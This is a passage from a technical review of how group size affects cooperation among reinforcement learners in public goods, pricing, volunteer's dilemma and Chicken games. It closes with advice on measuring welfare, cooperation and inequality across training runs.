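- the player's own last action and the action that most of the others took, with a tie counting as cooperation;
- the number of players who cooperated;
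- the player's own last action and the number of players who cooperated.

Cooperation fell for all four learners as the group grew. Those with majority memory also cooperated more in groups with an even number of players than in groups with an odd number. Barbosa and colleagues suspect that the majority rule causes this. In a group of five, each player has four opponents, so two defections produce a tie, which counts as cooperation. In a group of six, each player has five opponents, so ties cannot occur. More defection may therefore occur in an odd-sized group before any player responds.

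It is hard to tell whether group size itself causes the fall in cooperation, because with f fixed, the ratio of cost to gain also rises as players join. For learners without memory, the rising private cost is reason enough to defect more. Barbosa and colleagues also varied f in groups of five, where raising it from 2 to 3 lowers the ratio from 0.6 to 0.2. Cooperation rose sharply with f, so the payoffs have a strong effect even when the group size stays the same.

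The exploration rate ε mattered at least as much. In groups of five with majority memory, cooperation ranged from under 10% to almost 80% depending on ε, and was about 35% at ε = 0.001. With ε-greedy exploration, learners that counted the cooperators did worse than learners that saw only what the majority did, although the count contains more information.

The ranking changed when Barbosa and colleagues switched to an actor-critic method. In this method, a critic estimates the value of each action, here with the SARSA update, and an actor stores a probability of cooperating in each situation. The actor adjusts that probability according to whether the action did better or worse than the critic's estimate. The player can therefore learn to cooperate, for example, 60% of the time in a given situation, while an ε-greedy player nearly always takes the same action there. Actor-critic learners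 that remembered their own action and the number of cooperators reached over 80% cooperation in groups of five.

### A recovery rule with one free rider

The table shows how these learners came to behave. Each cell is the average probability that a player cooperates next.

| Cooperators in the last round | If the player cooperated | If the player defected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 58% |
| 1 | 18% | 6% |
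| 2 | 24% | 2% |
| 3 | 61% | 2% |
| 4 | 99.95% | 2% |
| 5 | 60% | – |

The group is stable when four players cooperate and one defects. The four almost always keep cooperating, and the free rider almost never joins them. Each cooperator earns 0.6 per round and the free rider earns 1.6.

If one of the four stops cooperating, it earns 1.2 in that round. But each of the other three then has a 61% chance of cooperating, so all three continue 23% of the time, and cooperation usually collapses within a few rounds. Once nobody is cooperating, each player has a 58% chance of trying again. Exactly four cooperate 24% of the time, which restores the stable arrangement. If a different number cooperate, the group usually returns to no cooperation and tries again. With these average probabilities, getting from no cooperators to four takes about ten rounds.

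This solves a problem in larger groups, where one defection usually makes too little difference for anyone to respond. Here, if any one of the four cooperators stops cooperating, the others stop too. The players have in effect turned the game into something like Chicken, where a player cooperates because cooperation would otherwise break down. The drawback is that the fifth player free rides permanently. Full cooperation does not last, because each player continues it with a probability of only 60%, so all five do so just 8% of the time.

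By contrast, Barbosa and colleagues found that groups cooperated less when more of their players learned tit for tat. Their learners had majority memory, so tit for tat meant copying what most of the others did. Suppose five such players are cooperating and one switches to permanent defection. Each of the other four still sees three cooperators and one defector, so they all keep cooperating, and the defector earns 1.6 per round instead of 1. A second defector would also go unpunished, because a tie counts as cooperation. If the whole group ever defects, the players keep copying each other's defection and cooperation never returns.

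This evidence is only a correlation, because the groups with less tit for tat also used the actor-critic method. These groups contained more players who always cooperated and more who did the opposite of the majority. Barbosa and colleagues suggest that these contrarians encouraged other players to cooperate by contributing when few did.

Another complication is that the researchers measured cooperation among players who had never met, not in the groups where they had learned. They trained a group for 20,000 rounds, took one player from it, and repeated this with new groups until they had enough players for a test group. The test group then played 1,000 rounds without learning, and the researchers measured cooperation over the last 100. They repeated this procedure 1,000 times for each condition.

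That could matter a lot if learners adopt fixed roles. Suppose every training group of five ends with four permanent cooperators and one permanent free rider. A test group with one random player from each of five training groups would contain exactly one free rider only 41% of the time. The recovery rule in the table works better among strangers, because its roles depend on the last round and the group can redistribute them. The method may favor flexible strategies over rigid ones that work just as well among familiar partners. It could also exaggerate the effect of group size, since a larger test group combines habits from more training groups.

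Other Q-learners in groups of five cooperated much less readily. In *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 of them on a grid, where each player formed a group with its four neighbours. Cooperation appeared only when the multiplier exceeded 3.29, compared with 4.59 among players who imitated successful neighbours. At 3.29 the ratio of cost to gain is 0.15, a quarter of the ratio at which Barbosa and colleagues' best learners cooperated over 80% of the time. The grid players explored ten times as often as Barbosa and colleagues' ε-greedy learners, and remembered only whether cooperators or defectors were more common among their neighbours. Cooperation can therefore differ more between two experiments with five-player groups than between group sizes within one experiment.

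### Cooperating by mistake

Players can cooperate often even when they have no individual incentive to. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (Mintz and Fu, 2024), five Q-learners without memory contributed about 85% of the time. Each contribution took 1 from the contributor and gave 0.9 to every group member, including the contributor. A player would therefore have gained only 0.1 by defecting, while full cooperation gave everyone a net gain of 3.5. The learners used Boltzmann exploration, and the contribution rate is an average over 100 runs of 500 rounds.

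Exploration explains part of this. The temperature was 0.5, so a private cost of 0.1 had little influence on the learners' choices. A player that knew the exact cost would still contribute 45% of the time at this temperature.

To contribute 85% of the time, however, a player must believe that contributing is worth about 0.87 more than defecting, when it is really worth 0.1 less. This large error is close to 0.9, the amount a player receives when one other person contributes, which suggests that it comes from the other players' actions. As Mintz and Fu note, most of a player's payoff depends on what the other four do. The 85% rate appeared when the learning rate was high, and a fast learner's estimate for each action is little more than the payoff from the last time it took that action. If it last contributed when most others did too, and last defected when few others contributed, contributing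 looks much better. Like the memoryless Q-learners that Waltman and Kaymak studied in pairs, these players confuse the effect of their own action with the effect of everyone else's.

Such cooperation tends to respond to the learning rate and discount factor differently from cooperation that depends on punishment. Mintz and Fu found most contributions with a high learning rate and a low discount factor. Barbosa and colleagues found the reverse with majority memory, where cooperation rose when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high. In their review of evolutionary games, Zheng and colleagues describe the same pattern for pairs of Q-learners, which cooperate most when they value both past experience and future rewards. If cooperation disappears when the discount factor rises, the players were probably not cooperating for the sake of future rewards.

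Exploration alone can also produce a moderate rate of cooperation. Stimpson and Goodrich considered players that predict the others' actions and then choose with Boltzmann probabilities. In their dilemma, the cost of contributing is the same whatever the others do, so the predictions don't affect the players' choices. Five players with four possible contribution levels contribute 36% of the maximum when they are moderately sensitive to payoffs, and 1% when they are ten times as sensitive. An experimenter who saw only the 36% might conclude that the group had partly learned to cooperate.

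An experimenter can reveal the difference by switching exploration off after training, forcing one player to defect and seeing how the others respond, or calculating whether one player could earn more by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Researchers who study pricing algorithms have used these checks the most.

### Firms as players

Firms that sell competing products face a similar dilemma. They all earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the others. Keeping prices high therefore counts as cooperation, even though it hurts customers. Economists have simulated such markets with Q-learners to find out whether pricing software could learn to collude without being instructed to.

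In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave each firm its own Q-learner, which chose among 15 prices and remembered every firm's last price. The discount factor was 0.95. They ran 1,000 sessions for each condition and stopped each one once no learner had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. They measured the profit gain, which is 0% when firms earn what they would in one-shot competition and 100% when they earn as much as a monopoly.

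The last column of the table shows their results. The ratio of cost to gain is calculated from their demand model. The cost is the extra profit a firm gives up by charging the monopoly price instead of making the most profitable price cut, and the gain is monopoly profit minus competitive profit. The fourth column shows the minimum discount factor at which grim trigger can sustain monopoly prices.

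| Firms | Values each learner must estimate | Cost ÷ gain | Discount factor needed | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,375 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 85% |
| 3 | 50,625 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 64% |
| 4 | 759,375 | 1.29 | 0.56 | 56% |

Collusion weakened with more firms but did not collapse. The incentive to undercut doubled relative to the gain from colluding, and each learner had 225 times as many values to estimate. Monopoly prices remained an equilibrium in all three markets because the firms' discount factor was far above the level needed to sustain them.

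Part of the decline came from how the learners were trained. Calvano and colleagues had kept the exploration schedule the same in every market, so learners in larger markets tried each combination of prices much less often. When they gave three firms more exploration and a lower learning rate, the profit gain rose from 64% to about 75%, which removed about half of the difference between two firms and three. An experimenter who trains every group for the same time, with the same settings, is likely to overstate how much extra players reduce cooperation.

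There is good evidence that these learners colluded, using punishment to support high prices. When Calvano and colleagues forced one firm in a two-firm market to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. With three firms, the punishments were longer and generally harsher. In the two-firm market, learners that had no memory or that put little weight on the future earned little more than competitive profits. In about half of the sessions, both firms were playing a best response to each other, and on average a firm could have earned only 0.2% more by changing its strategy.

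The study also shows that testing players with strangers, as Barbosa and colleagues did, can greatly change the results. After training, Calvano and colleagues put the firms into new pairs and switched exploration off. The profit gain immediately fell from 85% to about 20%. As the firms continued to learn, it recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time. Barbosa and colleagues' players could not recover in this way because they had stopped learning.

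In another variation, one firm entered and left the market at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. This disrupted collusion more than any other market change tested. The profit gain fell below 60%, and the firms played best responses in fewer than 10% of sessions. A changing number of players may therefore hinder collusion more than a large but constant number, although entry and exit also enlarged the Q-table.

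*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that, with few exceptions, the literature on algorithmic collusion covers only markets with two firms, even though both theory and experiments with people indicate that more firms make collusion harder. One exception is *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025), which compared markets of two and three firms run by Q-learners, by people or by a mixture. Customers always bought from the cheapest firm, and firms could set whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Werner simulated 10 million markets of each size, covering 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule.

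Two-firm markets run entirely by Q-learners were always more collusive than those that included people. In three-firm markets, a single algorithm among people made the market more competitive, but when most firms used an algorithm, prices could exceed those in all-human markets, especially if the people were inexperienced. The algorithms in the mixed markets had stopped learning before they played against people, so the results from those markets concern strategies that Q-learners had developed among themselves.

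Werner found that the most successful algorithms learned Pavlov. A third firm makes it much harder for Pavlov's single round of punishment to protect the highest prices. At the monopoly price of 4, two firms earn 120 each, and one that undercuts by 1 takes the whole market and earns 180. If both then charge the competitive price of 1 for a round, each earns 30. The undercutting firm gains 60 in the first round and loses 90 in the next, so one round of punishment is enough to deter a patient firm. With three firms, each earns 80 at the monopoly price. Undercutting gains 100, while a round of punishment costs only 60 at the competitive price and 80 even at a price of 0. Three firms therefore need longer punishments or a lower collusive price.

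But high prices don't always depend on punishment. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that any number of Q-learning firms with separate tables can become locked into a price, whether competitive or collusive. It also cites work by Abada and Lambin that traces apparent collusion to insufficient exploration. Firms that have stopped trying alternatives can keep prices high because they never discover that a price cut would raise their profits. If this happens more easily with more firms, perhaps because their tables are larger, a study that measured only prices could miss a decline in genuine collusion.

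It is also uncertain how far these results apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that collusion depends on details of the Q-learning method, and finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The simulations are still valuable for studying group size because they tested whether the players had a reason to cooperate.

### Separating group size from payoffs

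In both the pricing and public goods experiments, adding players weakened the incentive to cooperate, and cooperation fell. The satisficing learners also cooperated less in larger groups, even though they faced the same distribution of incentives at every group size. Group size therefore probably has a separate effect, at least on learners that must find cooperation by chance. The size of this effect for Q-learners is unclear, because they rarely cooperated even in pairs in the one experiment that controlled the ratio.

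Two other studies show that a decline in cooperation is not inevitable. *Perceptual Rationality* (2025) compared public goods groups of three, four and five, adjusting the multiplier for group size, and found largely similar results. Its players belonged to an evolving population and were not reinforcement learners. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026), Q-learners played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a network, and cooperation was highest when each had about three or four neighbours. The paper attributes this to a trade-off in which more neighbours give a player more information but also make its decision harder. These were two-player games, but the same trade-off could arise in a group whose members observe each other's actions.

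Barbosa and colleagues' design could separate the two causes if f increased with group size to keep the ratio constant. For example, three players at f = 2 and five at f = 2.5 have the same ratio. If the two groups cooperate equally, the change in payoffs is enough to explain the original difference between three and five players. If the larger group still cooperates less, something else about its size must matter.

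The remaining difference could come from weaker punishment or from harder learning. An experimenter could distinguish these by starting some groups with strategies that already sustain cooperation and others with random strategies. If cooperation breaks down in large groups that start out cooperating, it is hard to maintain there. If it survives in those groups but rarely emerges from random strategies, it is hard to learn. The larger groups should also get enough training to try each action in each situation as often as the smaller groups do. Otherwise the comparison would repeat the problem in the three-firm market, where half of the apparent effect of a third player disappeared with better training settings.

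## Adding players to Chicken

Independent learners rarely all end up defecting in Chicken, because a player earns more by cooperating when everyone else defects. Usually some players cooperate and the others defect. Adding players changes how many cooperate, which ones do, and how often everyone defects.

### The equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma

In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer always earns b − c, the benefit minus the full cost. At the symmetric equilibrium, abstaining is equally good, which means that c equals b times the chance that all the others abstain. Each player therefore abstains with probability

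q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)).

The chance that nobody volunteers is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)). If the cost is half the benefit, this chance rises from 25% in a pair to 42% in a group of five. A larger group has more potential volunteers, but each is less likely to volunteer, and the second effect is larger. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies the formula to animals that can warn their group of a predator. If the cost of giving the alarm is 0.3 times the cost of an attack, the chance that no animal gives it is 9% with two animals, 26% with ten and 29% with fifty.

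Each player earns b − c on average at this equilibrium, whatever the group size. Diekmann (1985) pointed out in *Volunteer's Dilemma* that a player could guarantee the same amount by always volunteering. With b = 4 and c = 2, five players earn a total of 10 per round. If one of them always volunteered and the others never did, the group would earn 18.

### How one player becomes the volunteer

Gradient learners without memory do not stay at this equilibrium. The slope of a learner's payoff with respect to its own probability of volunteering is

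b × (chance that all the others abstain) − c.

A learner therefore volunteers more often when that chance is above c/b and less often when it is below. At the equilibrium every slope is zero, but if one learner volunteers slightly more than the rest, the others have less reason to volunteer. As they cut back, the first learner has more reason to volunteer.

Near the equilibrium, each update widens the gap between any two players' probabilities by a fraction equal to the step size times c/q. With b = 4, c = 2 and a step size of 0.01, the gap grows by 4% per update with two players and by 2.4% with five. It grows tenfold in about 59 updates with two players and 98 with five, so roles take longer to form in the larger group.

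To see where this ends, consider the quantity

b × (chance that nobody volunteers) + c × (expected number of volunteers).

Each player's slope equals the rate at which this quantity falls as that player volunteers more. With small steps, all the learners therefore lower it and cannot cycle. In the five-player example, it is 4 when nobody volunteers or when two players always do, 3.3 at the mixed equilibrium, and 2 when one player always volunteers. The only stable outcomes are the N arrangements in which one player always volunteers and the others never do.

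If the learners follow exact gradients at the same learning rate, the one that starts with the highest probability of volunteering becomes the volunteer. It always faces the least willing set of partners, so its slope is always the highest. Learners that estimate the slope from sampled play can change places early on, when a few lucky or unlucky rounds can outweigh the small gaps between them.

Q-learners without memory can reach the same result in a different way. Suppose everyone abstains and the discount factor is zero. The first player to try volunteering gets 2 instead of 0 and keeps doing it, while the others now get 4 for abstaining. If two players start in the same round, both continue until one has abstained by accident often enough to learn that the other will volunteer. A learning rate above 0.5 can upset this arrangement. If the volunteer abstains once, the others get 0 and their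 estimate for abstaining falls from 4 to below 2. In the next round, every free rider that has learned that volunteering earns 2 will volunteer.

### Sharing the cost

Having exactly one volunteer is also an equilibrium in Snowdrift, where volunteers split the cost. In an example from *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2024), with b = 2 and c = 1, a player who joins a lone volunteer lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1.5.

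In the slope above, a volunteer's expected share of the cost replaces the full cost c. This raises the equilibrium probability of volunteering and weakens the players' tendency to diverge. The table again uses b = 4, c = 2 and a step size of 0.01.

| Players | Nobody volunteers, full cost | Nobody volunteers, shared cost | Growth of a gap per update, full cost | Growth of a gap per update, shared cost |
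|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 35% | 17% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 42% | 22% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 46% | 25% | 2.2% | 0.8% |

Sharing the cost makes failure less likely at the mixed equilibrium, but learners also stay near that equilibrium longer. In a short experiment, ten players might not divide into roles before training stops.

Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, proved that larger groups are less likely to produce the benefit at the mixed equilibrium, even when volunteers share the cost. They also sent questionnaires to students in Berne, asking whether they would volunteer in groups of two, four or eight. Sharing the cost increased volunteering, as the theory predicts, but the rates did not fit the equilibrium well. Larger groups can be more likely to succeed if extra volunteers reduce the cost enough. *The Volunteer's Dilemma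 with Cost Synergies* (2025) finds that this can happen when the cost of volunteering is low and falls exponentially with the number of volunteers.

### Pecking orders among learners

The most detailed experiment on roles in Chicken pairs agents within a larger population. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents. In each episode they paired the agents at random, and each pair played one round of Chicken. Each agent saw only its partner's identity. It had its own neural network, which PPO updated after every 512 episodes. Agents trained only with other members of their population.

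An agent got 5 for driving on against a partner who swerved, and the partner got −2. If both swerved, each got 0, and if neither did, each got −10. To measure dominance, the researchers calculated how often each agent drove on against each partner. They counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate was more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's.

In a shorter version of the paper, which gives group sizes from 6 to 20, Rachum and colleagues report that all 300 populations settled into a hierarchy. The populations of six produced 248 different hierarchies, none of which appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

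Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible hierarchies, of which only 720 have no cycle. If each pair had settled its roles independently, only about 2% of populations would have avoided cycles, but there were few cycles. An agent that learned to drive on against one partner was evidently more likely to do so against others, perhaps because a single network handled every partner. The order of the agents otherwise seems to have been arbitrary, since the researchers found roughly as many different hierarchies as one would expect if all 720 orders were equally likely.

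The two agents in each pair needed to recognise each other to behave differently. When Rachum and colleagues replaced the partner's identity with a random one in a larger share of episodes, the agents' behaviour differed less.

The hierarchies also passed to new agents. The researchers put some trained agents in a group with untrained ones, each of which took the place of an agent from the original population. With two trained agents and four new ones, a median of 80% of the relationships among the new agents matched those of the agents they had replaced, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trained agents drove on against partners in low positions in the hierarchy and swerved for those in high positions. A new agent could therefore learn from them whether to yield, and probably then did the same with other new agents.

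With these payoffs, a pair with fixed roles earns 3 in total, while two agents who both swerve earn 0. The hierarchy is therefore better for the population than mutual cooperation, so the game does not meet Leibo and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma. The hierarchy is also very unequal, since without cycles the top agent earns 5 per round and the bottom one loses 2.

The group size here is two, as in the Chicken environment in *RPM* (2022), where eight agents share a world but each encounter is a two-player game.

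### Learners with fixed neighbours

In *Emergence of anti-coordinated patterns in snowdrift game by reinforcement learning*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on grids where each had four, six or eight neighbours. Each learner chose one action for all its neighbours, based on its own last action and how many of them had cooperated, and received the average payoff from the two-player games. In each game, both players received 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one cooperated, it received 1 − g and the defector received 1 + g, where g was between 0 and 1.

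In random pairs, these payoffs give an equilibrium cooperation rate of 1 − g, which falls steadily as g rises. On the grids, cooperation fell in steps because the learners settled into regular patterns, each of which stayed the same over a range of g.

With four neighbours, the pattern was a checkerboard, in which half the players cooperated and each player did the opposite of its neighbours. With six neighbours this is impossible, because three mutual neighbours can't all choose differently with only two actions. Two patterns formed instead. At a learning rate of 0.1, Ding and colleagues' theory predicts that two thirds of players cooperate when g is below about 0.5, and one third when it is above. With eight neighbours there were three patterns, in which a quarter, half or three quarters of players cooperated.

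The theory assumes that a pattern recovers one round after a player explores. The theory failed when learners gave a lot of weight to the future and g was high, or when they had a high learning rate and six or eight neighbours. Fast learners reacted so strongly to their neighbours' explorations that patterns could not grow.

These learners also formed roles, with fixed neighbours serving the same purpose as recognising partners. Each player's payoff depended on the actions of five, seven or nine players, including itself. Cooperation has no consistent trend with group size, and the shape of the grid matters as much as the number of neighbours. For example, the theory gives a rise in cooperation from 50% with four neighbours to 67% with six at g = 0.25, but a fall from 50% to 33% at g = 0.75.

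### Reward-driven agents in large groups

Simulations of Chicken with many simple learners predate most of this work. *Applicability of the Analytical Solution to N-Person Social Dilemma Games* (Merlone, Sandbank and Szidarovszky, 2018) analyses agents that Miklos Szilagyi described in 2003 and later used to model the choice between cars and public transport. Each agent has a probability of cooperating. It adds its payoff times a learning rate to this probability after cooperating, and subtracts the same product after defecting. A negative payoff therefore makes the agent less likely to repeat its action.

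Merlone and colleagues simulated 2,500 such agents, usually in games where every agent's action affected everyone's payoff. They used the interpolation rule, in which payoffs depend on the share of players who cooperate. Mutual cooperation gave a payoff of 1 and mutual defection gave −1. The payoff for cooperating alone, S, then largely determined how the agents behaved.

If S was positive, cooperators always received a positive payoff, so cooperation reinforced itself. Once enough agents cooperated, defectors received a positive payoff too, and the population split permanently into agents who always cooperated and agents who always defected. If S was slightly negative, agents kept switching between cooperation and defection while the cooperation rate stayed nearly constant. For T = 3 and S = −0.5, the researchers' formula gives a rate of 24%, close to the 20% at which both actions have the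 same payoff. At 24%, both actions bring a small loss, so no agent settles on either.

In Chicken, S can be positive or negative, so either pattern can occur. Adding a constant to every payoff could switch a population from one pattern to the other, much as it can change how Q-learners behave. Agents that follow other rules can behave differently. In *A systematic analysis of the N-person chicken game*, Szilagyi and Somogyi simulated agents that copied whichever neighbour had just earned the most. The share of cooperators either became constant or oscillated around a constant value.

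Merlone and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours who affected each payoff, from eight to the whole grid. Their formula fitted slightly better with larger neighbourhoods, and small ones slightly raised cooperation. One reason for the weak effect is that payoffs depend on the proportion of cooperators, so 20% cooperation gives the same payoffs in a group of ten as in a group of a thousand. In the volunteer's dilemma, the number of cooperators matters because the group needs only one.

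### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the number of players in a single game where one volunteer is enough and every player learns independently. There is very little evidence on how the number of players affects cooperation in that setting. Souly and colleagues trained small groups in Snowdrift, but they were mainly interested in learners that anticipate one another.

*Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* studies a similar setting. Its players responded only to their own payoffs, and they cooperated less in Snowdrift groups of ten than in groups of five. But the 100 players met in random groups, so no group could settle on one player who always volunteered.

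In *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions*, each member of a simulated population either cooperates or defects until it copies someone else. Groups form at random, so some contain no cooperator, just as they would if everyone chose at random. Fixed roles prevent this failure only if the same players stay together or can recognise one another.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) kept the group size at three and varied the cost of volunteering instead. Copies of the same language model played a repeated volunteer's dilemma for 200 rounds, seeing up to 40 earlier rounds. Averaged over seven model families, models with only basic pretraining volunteered 81% of the time when the cost was 12.5% of the benefit and 70% when it was 87.5%. For models further trained with preferences or rewards, the rate fell from 46% to 34%. At the mixed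 equilibrium, it would fall from 65% to 6%, so the models responded much less to the cost than they would at equilibrium.

The 34% could come from one player in each group always volunteering, or from all three volunteering about a third of the time. During play, these models adapted only through the history in their prompts, not through weight updates, so their behavior provides little evidence about what independent learners would do during training.

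### Recognising failure

With five players and c/b = 0.5, the cooperation rate is 20% when one player always volunteers and 16% in the mixed equilibrium. Because these rates are so close, the share of rounds in which nobody volunteers is a much better sign of failure.

Large update steps can cause such rounds even when small ones would not. If everyone volunteers too often, all the learners reduce their probabilities at once and may overshoot. Near the mixed equilibrium with b = 4 and c = 2, the resulting swings grow when the step size exceeds 0.5 with two players, 0.21 with five or 0.10 with ten. An experimenter who uses the same step size for every group size could therefore mistake unstable learning for an effect of the game. A plot of the number of volunteers in each round would show the swings, which an average over the whole run could hide.

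Exploration can also make the regular volunteer stop volunteering. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, each free rider volunteers by accident 5% of the time. If the cost of volunteering is half the benefit, the regular volunteer does better to stop once the chance that someone else volunteers by accident exceeds 50%, which happens in groups of fifteen or more. Everyone then volunteers only by accident, and in a group of fifteen nobody volunteers in 46% of rounds. At ε = 0.01, the regular volunteer does better to stop only in groups of 140 or more. An experimenter can check for this by testing the trained group without exploration, because nobody would then volunteer.

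Even if someone volunteers in every round, it may always be the same player. With b = 4 and c = 2, that player earns 2 per round and everyone else earns 4. A free rider has no reason to take over unless the volunteer fails to volunteer more than half the time, so ordinary exploration won't shift the role to another player.

Taking turns would give each player b − c/N on average. It needs no punishment, because volunteering is the best choice for the player whose turn it is, provided the others abstain. The difficulty is agreeing on the order. A learner that remembers only its own last action and the number of volunteers cannot take part in a fixed rotation of three or more players, because after one player volunteers, each of the others has the same information whether its turn is next or later. A learner needs to remember who volunteered or have another signal, such as the round number.

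People can learn to take turns, but slowly. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had people repeatedly choose between a freeway and a side road. The freeway was always better for the individual, but a pair earned most if they took different roads. In a representative pair, steady alternation began only after about 220 of 300 rounds. Players who never changed roads could prevent it. Once a group of learners has settled on one volunteer, none of them changes any more, so turn-taking would probably have to emerge before the roles become fixed.

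## Measuring collective welfare across training runs

The claim that larger groups cooperate less depends on reducing thousands of rounds, several players and many training runs to one number for each group size. This section describes a sound way to do so.

1. Train many groups of each size, each from its own random initialisation.
2. Stop the learning, let each group play a test period, and record every player's actions and payoffs.
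3. Calculate cooperation, welfare and inequality separately for each run.
4. Classify each run by where it ended, for example in full cooperation, full defection or cooperation with one free rider.
5. Report the share of runs that ended in each way, with an interval, and compare these shares across group sizes.

Averaging across runs too early can erase the result, as it did with the fixed roles in Garcia Segura and colleagues' Chicken experiment.

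### Measures for a single run

Write Rᵢ for player i's average payoff per round during the test period.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Global welfare, W | the sum of all the Rᵢ |
| Welfare per player | W/N |
| Normalised welfare | (W − worst W)/(best W − worst W) |
| Cooperation rate | cooperative actions divided by all actions |
| Lowest payoff | the smallest Rᵢ |
| Gini coefficient | the payoff gaps between every pair of players, added up and divided by (N − 1)W |

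Collective welfare should be calculated from the game's payoffs, even if the learners train on something else. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) trained deep Q-learners on a utility that also compares a player's payoff with what the other action earned on average across the population. Adding up those utilities would not show how well the players did in the game. Their agents could also refuse to play with a neighbour, so a population of cooperators who all refused one another would have a cooperation rate of 100% but earn nothing.

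### Why totals are not comparable across group sizes

Under the additive rule that Souly and colleagues used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a group with k cooperators has a global welfare of

N + k(2N − 3).

Three players earn between 3 and 12 in total, and five players earn between 5 and 40. A total of 12 could come from three players who all cooperate or from five players when only one cooperates.

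Dividing the total payoff by the number of players only partly corrects for group size. Three players who all cooperate get 4 each, while five players with three cooperators average 5.2. The larger group has a lower rate of cooperation but still earns more per player, because each act of cooperation benefits more people.

Normalised welfare removes this effect. If universal defection counts as 0 and universal cooperation as 1, it equals

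k(2N − 3)/[N(2N − 3)] = k/N,

which is exactly the cooperation rate. The same is true in the shared pot and under the selfish-weight rule. A paper that reports both measures for one of these games has therefore reported one result twice. Under the interpolation rule with T = 5, the two measures differ a little because the first cooperator adds more than the last. Two cooperators among five players give a cooperation rate of 40% and a normalised welfare of 0.55.

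Normalising also removes information about the stakes. Under the additive rule, a normalised welfare of 0.5 with three players means an average gain of 1.5 points per player over mutual defection, while 0.4 with five players means a gain of 2.8 points. Papers should therefore also give welfare per player, because a larger group can score lower on the normalised scale even when its members gain more.

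The result also depends on which outcome counts as the worst. In Souly and colleagues' Tragedy of the Commons, universal defection gives a total of 0, but two cooperators, one short of the threshold, lose 3 each, for a total of −6. If −6 is the worst outcome, a group that always defects has a normalised welfare of 0.35 with four players and 0.27 with five. If universal defection is the worst, normalised welfare is 0 for both group sizes. Souly and colleagues plot normalised global welfare for all their games without stating which outcomes they set to 0 and 1.

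### Where welfare and cooperation part

In Snowdrift, one shoveller produces the same total payoff as many, so normalised welfare is simply the share of rounds in which somebody shovels. If each player independently shovels 20% of the time, normalised welfare is

1 − 0.8^N,

or 0.36 with two players, 0.67 with five and 0.89 with ten. Welfare rises steeply with group size although no player has become more cooperative.

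Cooperation can also fall much more than welfare. At the symmetric equilibrium with b = 4 and c = 2, the cooperation rate falls from 67% in pairs to 26% in groups of five, while normalised welfare falls only from 0.89 to 0.78. Researchers could therefore report either a collapse or a slight decline for the same players, depending on which measure they use.

Even together, the two measures do not show which players cooperate. The table compares five ways a group of five could play this game.

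| Behaviour | Cooperation rate | Normalised welfare | Lowest payoff | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody shovels | 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Each shovels 20% of the time, independently | 20% | 0.67 | 2.4 | 0 |
| The same player always shovels | 20% | 1 | 2 | 0.11 |
| The players take turns | 20% | 1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Everyone always shovels | 100% | 1 | 3.6 | 0 |

Three of these groups have the same cooperation rate. When a group moves from uncoordinated shovelling to one permanent shoveller, total welfare rises by half, but the worst-off player's payoff falls from 2.4 to 2. Turn-taking and universal shovelling give every player the same payoff and differ only in cooperation rate. A paper on Chicken therefore needs to report welfare, cooperation and inequality together.

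### Measuring inequality

The Gini coefficient in the first table follows *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022). It is 0 when all players earn the same and 1 when one player earns everything. The more common version divides by the number of players, N, instead of N − 1. If one player earns everything, that version gives 0.5 with two players and 0.8 with five, so inequality would appear to grow with the group only because of the formula.

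Adding a constant to every payoff changes the Gini coefficient but not the incentives. With three players, the additive rule and the shared pot with f = 2 are the same game on different scales. If two players cooperate and one defects, the payoffs are 2, 2 and 5 under the additive rule (a Gini coefficient of 0.33) and 0.33, 0.33 and 1.33 in the shared pot (a coefficient of 0.5). If the total payoff is negative, the coefficient is also negative and has no sensible meaning. The lowest payoff, measured from what players get under mutual defection, avoids both problems and is easier to interpret.

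Players who take turns shovelling look unequal in any single round, even though their payoffs are equal over five rounds. Inequality should therefore be calculated from each player's average payoff over the whole test period.

Welfare and equality can move in opposite directions, as Wei and colleagues found in their game Cleanup, where two agents collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. Independent learners ended with one cleaner and one free rider in all ten runs. Together they earned 0.12 per time step, and equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) was 0.34. Training each agent on the average of both agents' rewards raised the total to 0.18 but lowered equality to 0.06, and every run still had one cleaner. Wei and colleagues also apply the equality formula to the amount of cleaning each agent does, which measures how evenly the agents share the work. In Snowdrift, the same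 calculation would distinguish runs where one player always shovels from runs where players take turns.

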